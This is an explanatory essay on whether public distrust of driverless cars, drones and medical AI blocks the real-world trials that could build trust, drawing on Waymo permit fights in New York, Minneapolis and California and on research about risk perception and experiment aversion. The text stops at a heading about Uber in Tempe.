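# When Public Distrust Prevents the Testing That Could Build Trust

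## What the circular problem is

A driverless car, a delivery drone or a program that reads medical scans can do well in every laboratory test and still leave a regulator unsure how it will perform among real people. The usual way to find out is a real-world trial, with limited use on public roads, in the air or with patients. The circular problem arises when people distrust the system too much to allow the trial, so nobody gathers the evidence that might have settled their doubts.

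Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, began a small trial of this kind in New York City in the summer of 2025. It tested eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn, each with a trained employee behind the wheel. The testing stopped when the permits expired on March 31, 2026, although Waymo had reported no collisions, according to The City's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* (2026).

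The argument that such episodes form a circle has four links:

1. Distrust of a system leads officials to restrict it.
2. The restriction leads to fewer real-world trials.
3. Fewer trials leave an evidence gap, which is the difference between what a regulator needs to know to decide and what existing data can show.
4. The evidence gap keeps the distrust going.

Each of the four links is a causal claim that could be false even if the other three were true, and if any one of them is false, the problem is not circular.

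### What would have to be true

Distrust causes a restriction only if the officials who control the permits are acting on doubts about safety, their own or their voters', and would otherwise have allowed the trial. Opinion surveys alone can't establish that. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a study of perceived AI risk, trust and support for regulation, notes that researchers had neglected how the public's sense of risk relates to its trust in AI systems, companies and governance. Even a strong relationship between the two would be evidence of what people favor, which may differ from what officials do.

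Officials also restrict testing for reasons other than public distrust. When New York's permits lapsed, a spokesperson for the city's transportation department named public safety as the top priority in testing and added that policy would "center workers and their well-being". *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) blamed political opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labor unions. Massachusetts is a clearer example. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that, after objections from labor leaders, including a union representing more than 70,000 gig workers, the governor's office dropped a provision that would have legalized driverless ride-hailing. Drivers who expect to lose their livelihoods to driverless cars may well believe the cars are safe. One rough way to check whether distrust is behind a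 restriction is to ask whether proof of safety would end it. In Massachusetts it probably would not have.

Restricting testing in one place doesn't reduce it overall if the testing moves elsewhere. Waymo was already running without drivers in ten other US cities when its New York permits expired, so the effect of losing the New York trial depends on how well evidence from those cities applies there. Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner who directs a transportation research program at Hunter College, told The City that New York is "unlike any other place in the U.S.", with its aggressive pedestrians and its mix of slow bicycles and fast e-bikes. Waymo's spokesperson saw "strong foundational similarities" with San Francisco and elsewhere. New York lost little evidence when the trial ended if Waymo is right, and more if Schwartz is. A skeptic who argues that the city's streets are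 unusual therefore also strengthens the case for testing on them.

The missing trial must also have been able to give the regulator evidence that simulations, closed courses and records from other places could not. Small trials may not meet this condition. Waymo said it drove thousands of autonomous miles under its New York permit, according to *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026); the company cites 170 million driverless miles elsewhere. Human drivers also go thousands of miles without a crash, so a clean record over that distance is weak evidence that the cars are safer than people.

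Finally, the evidence gap can sustain distrust only if people are doubtful because evidence is missing and are willing to change their minds when it turns up. Schwartz is a test case. In July 2026 his team reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than New York's taxis and other for-hire vehicles, then retracted the report after Waymo pointed out serious flaws. The revised version found 62% fewer injury crashes for Waymo. *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) quotes Schwartz as expecting the cars to prove safer than professional drivers at some point, but asking whether the good behavior would last once ten companies were competing for the market. So safety data seems to have carried some weight with him, but his remaining worry was about future conduct, which data on today's cars can't settle. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993)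 traced conflicts over risk to social conditions that destroy trust, rather than to public ignorance or irrationality.

The loop also requires that the doubt behind the restriction be the same doubt the missing evidence would settle. Suppose a union blocks a trial because of concerns about jobs, but the trial would have measured crashes. There would be no circle, even though each link might look plausible on its own.

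### Who can stop a trial, and who can stop a sale

To test autonomous vehicles in New York City, a company needs one permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and another from the city, according to *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*, the city transportation department's guide for applicants. Either body can therefore prevent a trial. State law also requires a human monitor who can take over from the system to be present while it drives.

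Cities elsewhere have less say, and some want more. San Diego's transportation officials called for greater local control over driverless cars in November 2026, as Murga reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026). The Minneapolis city council failed to override the mayor's veto of an ordinance requiring a person in every autonomous vehicle, according to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026). The main decision about drones in the United States is national, since the Federal Aviation Administration controls the airspace. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may market software that counts as a medical device, but a hospital can still decline to try it on its patients.

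A company can also stop on its own. After California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, Waymo paused freeway driving across the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order had no force, among the places where the company had allowed it. Counting the trials that ended is therefore a poor way to measure how many were ended by regulators.

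Permission to test a system usually doesn't include permission to deploy it, which means using it as an ordinary product or service without the limits of a trial. A company that wants to carry paying passengers in New York must satisfy the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission as well as hold the two testing permits. California issues separate permits for driverless testing and deployment, and its freeway order restricted both, as MyNewsLA reported in *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The distinction matters for the circular problem because a regulator can refuse deployment and let research continue. The law separates the two, but deployed cars also produce crash records, usually far more than a trial can.

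Some proposals further blur the line between testing and commercial service. In February 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a plan that would have let companies apply to pilot driverless services outside New York City; Bloomberg's *New York's Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026) described the same plan as one for commercial robotaxis. A regulatory sandbox formalizes this middle ground by having a regulator supervise a limited trial, sometimes relaxing certain rules while the trial lasts. Taiwan passed a sandbox law for unmanned vehicles in 2018.

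### Distrust, caution and whether a system deserves trust

California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave reasons more specific than public distrust for banning Waymo from freeways. It said that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, that the company's earlier corrections had not stopped such incursions, and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles on another freeway. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, also reported Waymo's reply that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Whether the response was proportionate is debatable, but the department acted on evidence from cars already on the road. This is nearly the reverse of the circular problem, in which officials restrict a system because they know too little about it.

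A regulator's caution and the public's distrust can increase each other, because commissioners answer to elected politicians and a regulator's warning makes headlines. To show that caution caused a restriction, one looks at the hazards and missing data the regulator cited, while showing that public distrust caused it requires some sign that the regulator would have decided differently if the public had been more trusting.

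Trust is the willingness to rely on something, and trustworthiness is whether it deserves that reliance. Waymo's spokesperson told The City that the company's cars have 92% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers where it operates, which bears on trustworthiness. The spokesperson also said that 73% of people surveyed in San Francisco feel safe with Waymo on their streets, which measures trust. Both figures came from the company, but they could be wrong for quite different reasons, and either could rise while the other fell. A trial can measure trustworthiness directly, but it affects trust only if people hear of the results, believe them, and care about what the trial measured.

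So distrust is sometimes justified. If a car keeps driving into construction zones, people are right to distrust it there, and a good trial should make them distrust it more.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The circle resembles an older problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can easily change how it develops but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge's book, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Companies have built factories by then, and other people have arranged their lives and laws around the product.

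Both problems begin with early ignorance about a technology. In Collingridge's case, people learn what the technology does as it spreads, but too late for the knowledge to be of much use. In the circular problem, early control prevents use and so prolongs the ignorance that seemed to justify it. People worried about Collingridge's problem will therefore want to slow a technology down, while those worried about the circular problem will want to allow more use of it.

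A limited trial seems to address both problems, since it produces knowledge while the technology is still easy to withdraw. This is roughly the approach Collingridge favored. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that he did not claim the dilemma was insurmountable. His remedies included keeping several technical options open, making systems less sensitive to error and keeping decisions easy to correct. He also preferred many small units to a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), which includes driverless cars among its examples, describes two ways out of the dilemma: regulation flexible enough to follow new knowledge, and early attempts to predict the futures a technology might bring.

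Small trials, however, show only some of the effects that concerned Collingridge. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that many effects become evident only after people have deployed a technology, scaled it up and built social and economic routines around it. A trial of eight cars can reveal crashes, but it can't show whether a large fleet would congest Manhattan or put the city's taxi drivers out of work. Congestion was Kuntzman's objection in *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic* (2026), which allowed that the cars might be safer. The evidence gap on such objections is real, and more trials of the same size would do almost nothing to close it.

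### Other reasons for missing evidence

Evidence can be missing for reasons unrelated to distrust. Three alternative explanations are worth testing alongside the circular one, and each implies a different remedy.

Developers may have the data and keep it to themselves. Waymo would not tell The City what it had learned from the New York trial, and Schwartz called all the driverless-car companies "opaque with their data". If so, more trials would mostly produce more data that the public can't see, and the remedy would be to require disclosure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that it is counterproductive to postpone transparency rules because they are "not evidence-based". This is persuasive, since such rules are one of the ways outsiders get evidence. However, Waymo submitted ten reports and met the city's transportation department more than twenty times, so officials may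 know a good deal that the public does not. Schwartz's team also had enough data to publish a comparison and later correct an error in it.

Another possibility is that trials take place but their design is too weak to answer the question. New York's permit set an exposure cap, limiting the trial to eight vehicles. Because a human monitor sat in every car, nobody can tell from the absence of collisions alone what the cars would have done unaided. Running the same trial for another year would not fix this. If lawmakers required the monitor because they distrusted the cars, then distrust produced the weak design and this explanation is part of the circular problem, but it is a separate explanation if a company asked for a small fleet because that was all it wanted.

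Approval may also be so easy that nobody needs a trial. In September 2026 New Yorkers began to notice Tesla's Cybercabs on the streets, each with a steering wheel and a person in the driver's seat. Khalifeh reported that city officials contacted the company after spotting the cars. The city's transportation department classed the system as driver assistance, because a human has to watch the road throughout, and said Tesla therefore needed no testing permit. Similarly, if a company may sell medical software based on a retrospective study, which tests the system on existing records, it has little commercial reason to pay for a prospective study, which follows the system's use on new cases. A regulator in that position would get more evidence by asking for more before approval, whereas one facing the circular problem would get more by allowing more trials.

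## Why distrust is slow to change

Slovic, an American psychologist who studies how people judge risk, argued in 1993 that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He named this the asymmetry principle. If he is right, a good safety record will win people over slowly at best, even when they distrust a system because evidence is missing.

### The asymmetry principle

The principle has four parts, and the simplest is that bad events are more visible than good ones. An accident happens at a particular time and place, so reporters can cover it. Safety mostly consists of nothing happening, and newspapers don't report that a driverless car took its passenger to the airport safely. Another part is that someone who hears of one good event and one bad event will usually change their mind more because of the bad one.

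People also tend to find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. With driverless cars they have a fairly good reason, since much of the good news comes from the companies that sell the rides, while a company that admits a fault is speaking against its own interest. Distrust also leads people to avoid the contact that could correct it, which researchers on learning call the hot stove effect. Someone who is afraid of driverless cars won't ride in one, and so never finds out what the ride is like. If a city refuses a permit, its residents can't ride in one there even if they want to.

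For his own data, Slovic asked 103 students to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly each of 45 hypothetical news events about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust. Half gave a 6 or 7 to the news that people living near the plant were in worse health than average, but only 18.3% did so for the news that they were in better health. The good event with the strongest effect was the creation of a citizens' board with the power to shut the plant down, which 38.4% rated 6 or 7.

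The board came out ahead, which is surprising because it isn't evidence that the reactor is safe. Setting up the board doesn't change the reactor, but it lets the neighbors stop it.

Some later work also suggests that control matters. In a well-known study of 90 students, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) found that people's trust in the authorities was related to how risky they thought something was only when they felt they knew little about it. If so, informing people should make their fears depend less on whom they trust. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with 1,070 participants and 33 risks in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, and their results contradicted the earlier finding. In a further analysis, they found signs that people rely more on the authorities when they have too little personal control over a threat. They had not properly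 specified that analysis in advance, so this result is tentative and needs further testing. If it holds, it probably applies to a pedestrian in front of a driverless car, who has little control over what the car does.

Slovic's study is weak evidence for a general law. His participants were students who read about imaginary events and predicted how their own trust would change. Someone who expects bad news to destroy their trust in a plant may still keep living next to it. But the basic result has held up at least once for another technology. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones.

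Another possible explanation for this pattern is that people tend to believe news that agrees with what they already think, so someone who already dislikes a technology will find bad news about it easier to believe. A survey of mostly hostile people would then show bad news affecting trust more than good news, even if bad news were not inherently more influential. The two explanations predict different responses to a successful trial. If bad news simply carries more weight, good results should raise everyone's trust a little. If people are protecting their existing opinions, good results will mostly please those who already favored the trial.

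### When one accident should outweigh many quiet days

It would be a mistake to treat the whole asymmetry as a bias. Accidents really are more informative than days without them.

Suppose a new system is equally likely to be one of two kinds. The safer kind has a serious accident on one day in 10,000, and the more dangerous kind on one day in 1,000. An accident is ten times as likely with the dangerous kind, so a single accident raises the probability that the system is dangerous from 50% to 91%. A day without an accident is almost as likely with the dangerous kind (99.9%) as with the safer kind (99.99%), so it lowers the probability only from 50% to about 49.98%. After one accident, it would take about 2,557 days without another, or seven years, to bring the probability back to 50%.

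Someone who reasoned perfectly from these numbers would therefore respond much like Slovic's students, losing trust in a day and taking years to regain it.

The health ratings may be partly reasonable too. Worse health near a nuclear plant suggests that the plant could be making people ill, while better health suggests at most that the plant is harmless, and might only mean that the neighbors are rich. Because the two events aren't equally informative, we can't use the gap between 50.0% and 18.3% to determine how much of the students' reaction was bias.

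However, perfect reasoning doesn't make distrust permanent. In the example, the many tiny gains in trust balance the rare large losses on average, and if the system is the safer kind, the gains eventually outweigh the losses. But this only works for people who count the days without accidents, and most people don't, because nobody tells them about those days. A person can give each accident exactly the weight it deserves and still end up far too distrustful, because they hear only about the accidents.

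A trial meant to build trust could reduce it instead. Even a self-driving system that is safer than human drivers will eventually crash, and the news will cover it. Publishing the miles driven along with the crashes would help, at least with people who believe the figures.

### Do people object to experiments as such?

People might oppose a trial because they dislike experiments on people, which has little to do with the system being tested. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies of this, with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about someone who either adopted policy A for everyone, adopted policy B for everyone, or assigned people to A or B at random to see which worked better. They then rated that decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

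In the first study, a hospital director wanted to reduce infections by reminding doctors of standard safety precautions. Printing the precautions on the doctors' ID badges got an average rating of 3.93, and putting them on a poster got 4.35. Randomly assigning patients to one or the other got 2.74. The experiment's lower rating is strange, because the director had no evidence for either policy, and every patient would still get one that people found acceptable.

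The participants' comments give some idea of why. Across four of the studies, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy, although the policy was no more voluntary. Another common objection (24%) was that the experimenter was playing with lives or treating people as guinea pigs. Some participants thought that the experts already knew the right answer, or ought to. Healthcare workers reacted much as everyone else did.

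In one of the scenarios, about the design of autonomous vehicles, 11.5% of participants objected to one policy, 19.0% to the other, and 28.0% to an experiment comparing them.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that numbers like these can arise even if nobody minds experiments. They gave the example of two desserts, one with dairy and one with peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 30% would object to each dessert, but 60% would object to handing them out at random. They argued that researchers should compare the experiment with whichever of the two policies each person likes less.

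Each of Meyer and colleagues' participants had seen only one option, so Dietvorst and his coauthors had to estimate how people would rate the policy they liked less by pairing ratings from different people. In the seven scenarios they reanalyzed, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the less-liked policies 3.44, so these ratings show no aversion to experiments beyond dislike of the policies themselves. The driverless-car figures also fit their account well, since the shares objecting to the two policies add up to 30.5%, slightly more than the 28.0% who objected to the experiment.

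They left out the hospital scenario and a similar one about blood pressure drugs, where the aversion was stronger, and criticized the design of both. In the hospital experiment, for example, the director knows of two cheap ways to prevent deaths but uses only one for each patient, for no stated reason.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked each of 1,955 participants to rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of the five scenarios, including the hospital one, people on average rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. So Dietvorst and his coauthors were wrong that objections to the policies fully explain objections to the experiments. But they were right about driverless cars, the one scenario where this aversion did not appear. The experiment averaged 3.62 there, against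 3.31 for the less-liked policy, and 42% of participants ranked it best. Heck and colleagues could not say why.

Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, challenged how widely the finding of experiment aversion applies. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that her participants may have stopped paying attention because they had to read long descriptions of hospitals and rate each one on six dimensions.

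For new technology, the most useful later result comes from medicine. In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople in the first year of the Covid pandemic. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% rated the experiment as worse than either of the options it compared. The aversion was weakest for trials of new Covid drugs and vaccines, where, according to the paper, no sensible person thought the right treatment was already obvious. Perhaps people mind an experiment less when they can see that nobody knows the answer. If so, regulators who want the public to accept a trial should be open about how much they don't know.

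All of these studies measured what people think is appropriate, and people don't always act on that. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, compared the two using a German program that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. When they asked people which option was morally best, 39% picked the experiment over adopting either policy for everyone. When they asked a different group what they would do if the decision were theirs, 61% chose the experiment. They then had 500 people cast real votes, any one of which might decide what happened to 200 households, and 72% voted to experiment. So did 67% of a small group of policy-makers and practitioners.

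In the same researchers' hypothetical scenario about autonomous cars, only 21% called the experiment the morally best option. That is less encouraging than Heck and colleagues' result, though the question and the country were different. Support in this scenario also rose when people had to say what they would choose. Nobody in these studies had a real vote on driverless cars, which carry a risk of hitting people that a refrigerator program does not.

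Experiment aversion is therefore probably a real obstacle to some medical trials, but it is a doubtful explanation for restrictions on driverless cars. The studies also concerned randomized comparisons of two things people already accept, whereas a city deciding on a first trial has to deal with people who don't accept the car at all. Meyer and colleagues warn that officials who expect complaints about an experiment may skip it and adopt the policy for everyone. The evidence would then be missing even though people, if anything, trusted the policy too much.

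### How much people trust driverless cars now

Recent surveys find widespread unease about driverless cars, but they measure different kinds of it. In 2025 AAA, the American motoring organization, asked US drivers about riding in a self-driving vehicle. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reported that 13% would trust the ride, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 61% were afraid and 26% were unsure, according to *AAA*, a summary of the same survey by the local radio station KQAK.

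In *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, by the polling company YouGov, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Most Londoners are also uncomfortable with them, but YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that they tend to expect the cars to become as safe as human-driven ones one day. They think the technology isn't ready yet, and a trial could help with that kind of doubt.

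Being afraid to ride does not imply wanting a ban either. A poll that Ardary reported in June (*Poll*, 2026) found that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. A regulator who looked only at the share of people afraid to ride would overestimate the opposition to a well-supervised trial.

The trend is less clear. AAA's figure rose between 2024 and 2025, and *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) described Americans in October as warming to the cars. But over a longer period, *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers had become less comfortable with both robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars.

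This is a problem for the circular argument. Between 2019 and 2025, driverless taxis went from small trials to paid service in several American cities, and far more evidence about them became available. If a lack of evidence were the main reason for continued distrust, comfort should have gone up. But the evidence may never have reached most people. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of Los Angeles County residents had recently used a driverless ride service, even though Waymo carries paying passengers there. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents between February and May 2026, and most were skeptical of the cars' safety. A single survey can't show whether people are skeptical because they haven't tried the cars or haven't tried them because they are skeptical. Studies that measure the same people's attitudes before and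 after a ride are better suited to answering that question.

Zhang and colleagues found that comfort with driverless subways and trains rose over the same years that comfort with driverless cars fell. People evidently don't have one general attitude to automation, so these numbers are an unreliable guide to how they feel about delivery drones or software that reads their scans. People can decline a ride in a driverless car, but they can't stop a drone from flying overhead, and they may never learn that a program looked at their X-ray.

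### Fear of crashes and fear of job losses

Surveys of trust can also mix up two different worries. Among the American drivers in Zhang and colleagues' research, the most common concern was that the vehicle would malfunction. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that people in Britain fear job losses most. A road trial could ease the fear of malfunctions, but not the fear of job losses.

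UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* describes a study, led by Behram Wali, of 4,631 US adults' answers to a Pew Research Center survey. About 85% said that ride-hailing and delivery drivers would lose their jobs if driverless cars became widespread, and over 62% said they would probably or definitely turn down a ride in one. More than 46% expected the cars to widen the gap between rich and poor, while about 6% expected them to narrow it.

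Pew collected the answers in November 2021, when very few Americans had seen a driverless car, so the answers are a poor guide to how many people would refuse a ride today. Some of the 85% who predicted that drivers would lose their jobs may still think the cars are worth it.

Still, the study is good evidence that the two worries are separate. By simple arithmetic, at least a fifth of the respondents must have expected job losses without ruling out a ride. More strikingly, people with more education and income, and those who knew more about automated vehicles, tended to be more willing to ride in one but also more likely to believe that the technology would disrupt jobs and worsen inequality.

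A company that convinces the public that its technology is safe may therefore still face much of the opposition. Wali's proposals include retraining for drivers and a stronger social safety net. A government could start on either without waiting for trial results.

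## How distrust limits trials of driverless cars

Surveys in many places find that people are uneasy about driverless cars, but their unease can limit a trial only if someone with legal power over the cars turns it into a rule. Minneapolis came close to adopting such a rule in 2026, and most of the steps are easy to follow because they took place in public hearings and recorded votes.

### How Minneapolis nearly required a person in every driverless taxi

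Waymo started testing in the Twin Cities in November 2025 with fewer than ten cars, all with a person in the driver's seat, according to *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026). Minnesota had no rules specific to driverless cars. In 2025, a task force that the governor had convened in 2019 recommended that the state allow them under new regulations. Legislators of both parties agreed the next spring that the state needed such rules, but they disagreed about the cars' safety and effect on the local economy, and no bill passed.

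In June 2026, some members of the Minneapolis City Council joined labor organizations and rideshare drivers to announce a licensing ordinance for driverless vehicles, according to MinneapoliMedia's *Minneapolis Moves to Regulate Driverless Vehicles Before Waymo Arrives* (2026). By September, the proposal also required every driverless taxi to carry a human monitor, who would be a licensed driver earning at least the minimum wage and able to reach the steering, brakes and accelerator.

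The council held a public hearing on September 22. A week later the ordinance cleared a committee by 7 votes to 4, and on October 1 the full council passed it. Mayor Jacob Frey explained his veto in an interview the next day (described in Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). The council tried to override the veto on October 15, FOX 9 reported. It needed nine votes and got seven, with five members opposed (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*).

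Rogelberg discussed the proposal alongside a national Pew poll in which 71% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car. That unease probably made the ordinance easier to propose, but drivers with a great deal to lose pushed it forward, and they already had allies in city government. In 2024 the council had overridden the same mayor's veto by 10 votes to 3 to raise rideshare drivers' pay (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council overrides Frey’s veto on ordinance boosting rideshare driver pay*, 2024). An election had changed the council since then, so the two votes aren't strictly comparable.

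### The case for the monitor

Robin Wonsley, a council member who co-wrote the ordinance, called it a basic protection while the city worked out fuller rules. She wanted more information about safety first, and pointed to Waymo cars in other cities that had caused traffic jams, got in the way of first responders and passed stopped school buses. The ordinance would not take effect until October 2027, which she said would leave time to adjust it. City staff were preparing a report on safety and job losses, which the council expected in October, the same month it voted on the ordinance.

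Supporters also had a good point about accountability. Minnesota's traffic laws are mostly written for cars with a driver who can take responsibility after a crash or during a traffic stop. With a monitor in the seat, the police would have someone to talk to.

Most of the argument was about work, though. Thousands of people in Minneapolis drive for Uber and Lyft. Jamal Osman, another council member, told MPR News that those drivers spend their earnings in the city, whereas the money people spend on Waymo rides goes "back to Silicon Valley" (*Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions as Waymo test-driving continues*, 2026).

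Concern about safety and concern about jobs could each lead members to require a monitor, so it is hard to tell how much either contributed. The minimum-wage clause does nothing for safety, but the driver's license requirement plausibly helps. An amendment that removed the monitor once the cars had met an agreed crash record would help separate the motives, because members worried mainly about jobs would have to oppose it.

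Waymo called the proposal a "de facto ban", and Frey's spokesperson called it "a back door ban" that would provoke the state into overruling the city. "Ban" is a fair description of its effect on a taxi business. Much of the commercial appeal of a driverless taxi is that nobody has to pay a driver, and a company that pays for both the sensors and a person in the seat will struggle to compete with Uber. But the ordinance would have let the trial then under way continue indefinitely, because Waymo's test cars in Minneapolis already had people behind the wheel. It would have blocked the next stage, in which the cars drive with nobody in the front seat.

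That stage may not be legal in Minnesota. Some council members thought that the absence of rules left companies free to put driverless cars on the road. Scott Dibble, a state senator drafting legislation on the subject, believed the opposite, according to MPR News' *Waymo in Minneapolis* (2026). It is also unclear whether a city can regulate the cars at all, according to MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026), published before the final vote. If Dibble is right, the ordinance would not have changed what was legal, at least until the legislature acted.

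The ordinance's backers promised to try again. Waymo had not started carrying passengers in Minneapolis when the override failed, and the council in neighboring St. Paul had just asked its planning commission to study possible rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protections, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

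### San Diego, Boston, New York and Washington

San Diego's city council was more united than Minneapolis's but had less effect. On September 14, 2026, it unanimously passed a resolution urging state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). The resolution was only a request and restricted nothing, because state agencies hold that power in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers.

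The politics in San Diego were much like those in Minneapolis. After Waymo announced in November 2025 that it was coming to the city, Sean Elo-Rivera, a council member who chaired the regional transit board's taxi committee, proposed that the board oppose the plan. The board voted 12 to 1 in January to take the matter to the legislature and the governor, according to KPBS (2026). A statement published by the City of San Diego (2026) called the position "pro-worker, pro-safety, and pro-democracy". Two council members held an event with transportation workers and labor leaders on the day of the September vote, as announced in KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026). Local officials were still asking in November, Murga reported.

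Los Angeles has also wanted a say over driverless cars for some time. In September 2025, its transportation department recommended that the city support bills giving local governments one, in *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles* (Rubio-Cornejo, 2025). Cities that can't regulate the cars sometimes use their control over land instead. In August 2026, Culver City, next to Los Angeles, considered a 45-day moratorium on depots for driverless fleets. Two council members voted for it, one voted against and the mayor abstained, so it failed, according to Culver City Crossroads' *City Council Refuses Moratorium on AV Fleet Facilities* (2026). A moratorium on depots would not have produced any evidence about how the cars drive, but it could have made a fleet harder to run.

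Rogelberg wrote that no other American city had proposed a measure like Minneapolis's, but Boston councilors had proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would have required a human safety operator in driverless taxis and a study of their effects. The state made the more important decision in 2026, when the Massachusetts governor's office dropped its provision to legalize driverless ride-hailing. That left companies without the clear legal permission they had wanted, whatever the city council did.

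Waymo's testing permits in New York City expired in March 2026 without anyone having to vote against the company. A month earlier, the governor had withdrawn her plan for driverless services elsewhere in the state. State law already requires a monitor in the car, so a city that wants to keep empty cars off its streets doesn't need to pass an ordinance like the one in Minneapolis.

Washington, DC also required a monitor when Waymo announced in March 2025 that it would carry passengers there the following year. Waymo needed the District's council to change the law, but the council had not done so by the start of 2026. Charles Allen, who chaired the council's transportation committee, first wanted a safety study from the District's transportation department. Of these cases, Allen's position comes closest to the circular problem, because it made permission to run the cars without a monitor depend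 on evidence about safety. But such a study can draw on cities where the cars already run without drivers, so the council could get at least some of its evidence without a local trial.

Officials in Boston, New York and Washington could keep driverless taxis out by doing nothing, while those in San Diego had to persuade the state to change its position. Minneapolis fell between these cases because people disagreed about how to interpret existing law.

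### What a human monitor does to the evidence

When a rule requires a person to monitor a driverless car, the trial tests the car and the person who corrects it together, as with New York's eight cars, rather than the car alone. The rule looks like a compromise because the cars still drive, the company still collects data, and the monitor is there to prevent a disaster.

Suppose one company's cars make a dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles, and the monitors riding in them catch 95% of these mistakes. Another company's cars make one every million miles, but their monitors are less alert and catch half. Both companies will have one crash every two million miles. A regulator comparing their crash records would conclude that they were equally safe, yet if the monitors got out, the first company's cars would crash ten times as often as the second's.

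To tell the two apart, the regulator needs to know what would have happened if the monitor had done nothing. Companies estimate this by replaying each takeover in a simulator. In a 2020 report on 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a monitor, Waymo researchers counted 18 actual collisions or contacts and another 29 in simulation that the monitors had apparently prevented. More than half of the total therefore appeared only in simulation. These estimates depend on the simulator's assumptions about how other drivers and pedestrians would have reacted, and the company usually runs the simulator.

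A serious failure can leave no trace in a crash record if the driver prevents the crash. Phoenix Stremski, a resident at the Minneapolis hearing, owns a Tesla and uses its self-driving features most of the time. She said that during road construction the car had tried to drive her into a 15-foot-deep ditch. She took over, so there was no crash to report. Her story is weak evidence about Waymo because it concerns a different company's car, whose features are sold as driver assistance.

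Monitors also hide failures unrelated to collisions. When a power outage in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo cars blocked streets. A person in the front seat could have driven each car out of the way. The blocked streets and delayed fire engines that worried Wonsley happen mostly when cars have nobody in them, so a city that requires a monitor will learn very little about these problems.

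Monitored testing is still useful. Waymo used its early drives in Minneapolis to map the city and see how the cars handled winter, and every takeover can reveal a weakness for engineers to fix. Starting with a monitor is sensible, but monitored tests can't supply the rider-only miles, driven with no human monitor inside, that a regulator needs before letting the monitor leave.

California treats the monitor as one stage among several. After barring Waymo from freeways in November 2026, the state still let it test there with a trained specialist in the car. The ban was the second halt that year to the company's freeway rides in the state, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. To bring back the driverless rides, Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions, Paoletto reported.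 The monitored testing therefore has a purpose and a possible end, whereas a permanent rule like the one in Minneapolis could produce the same data for years without anyone having decided what the data would need to show.

### Uber and the death in Tempe

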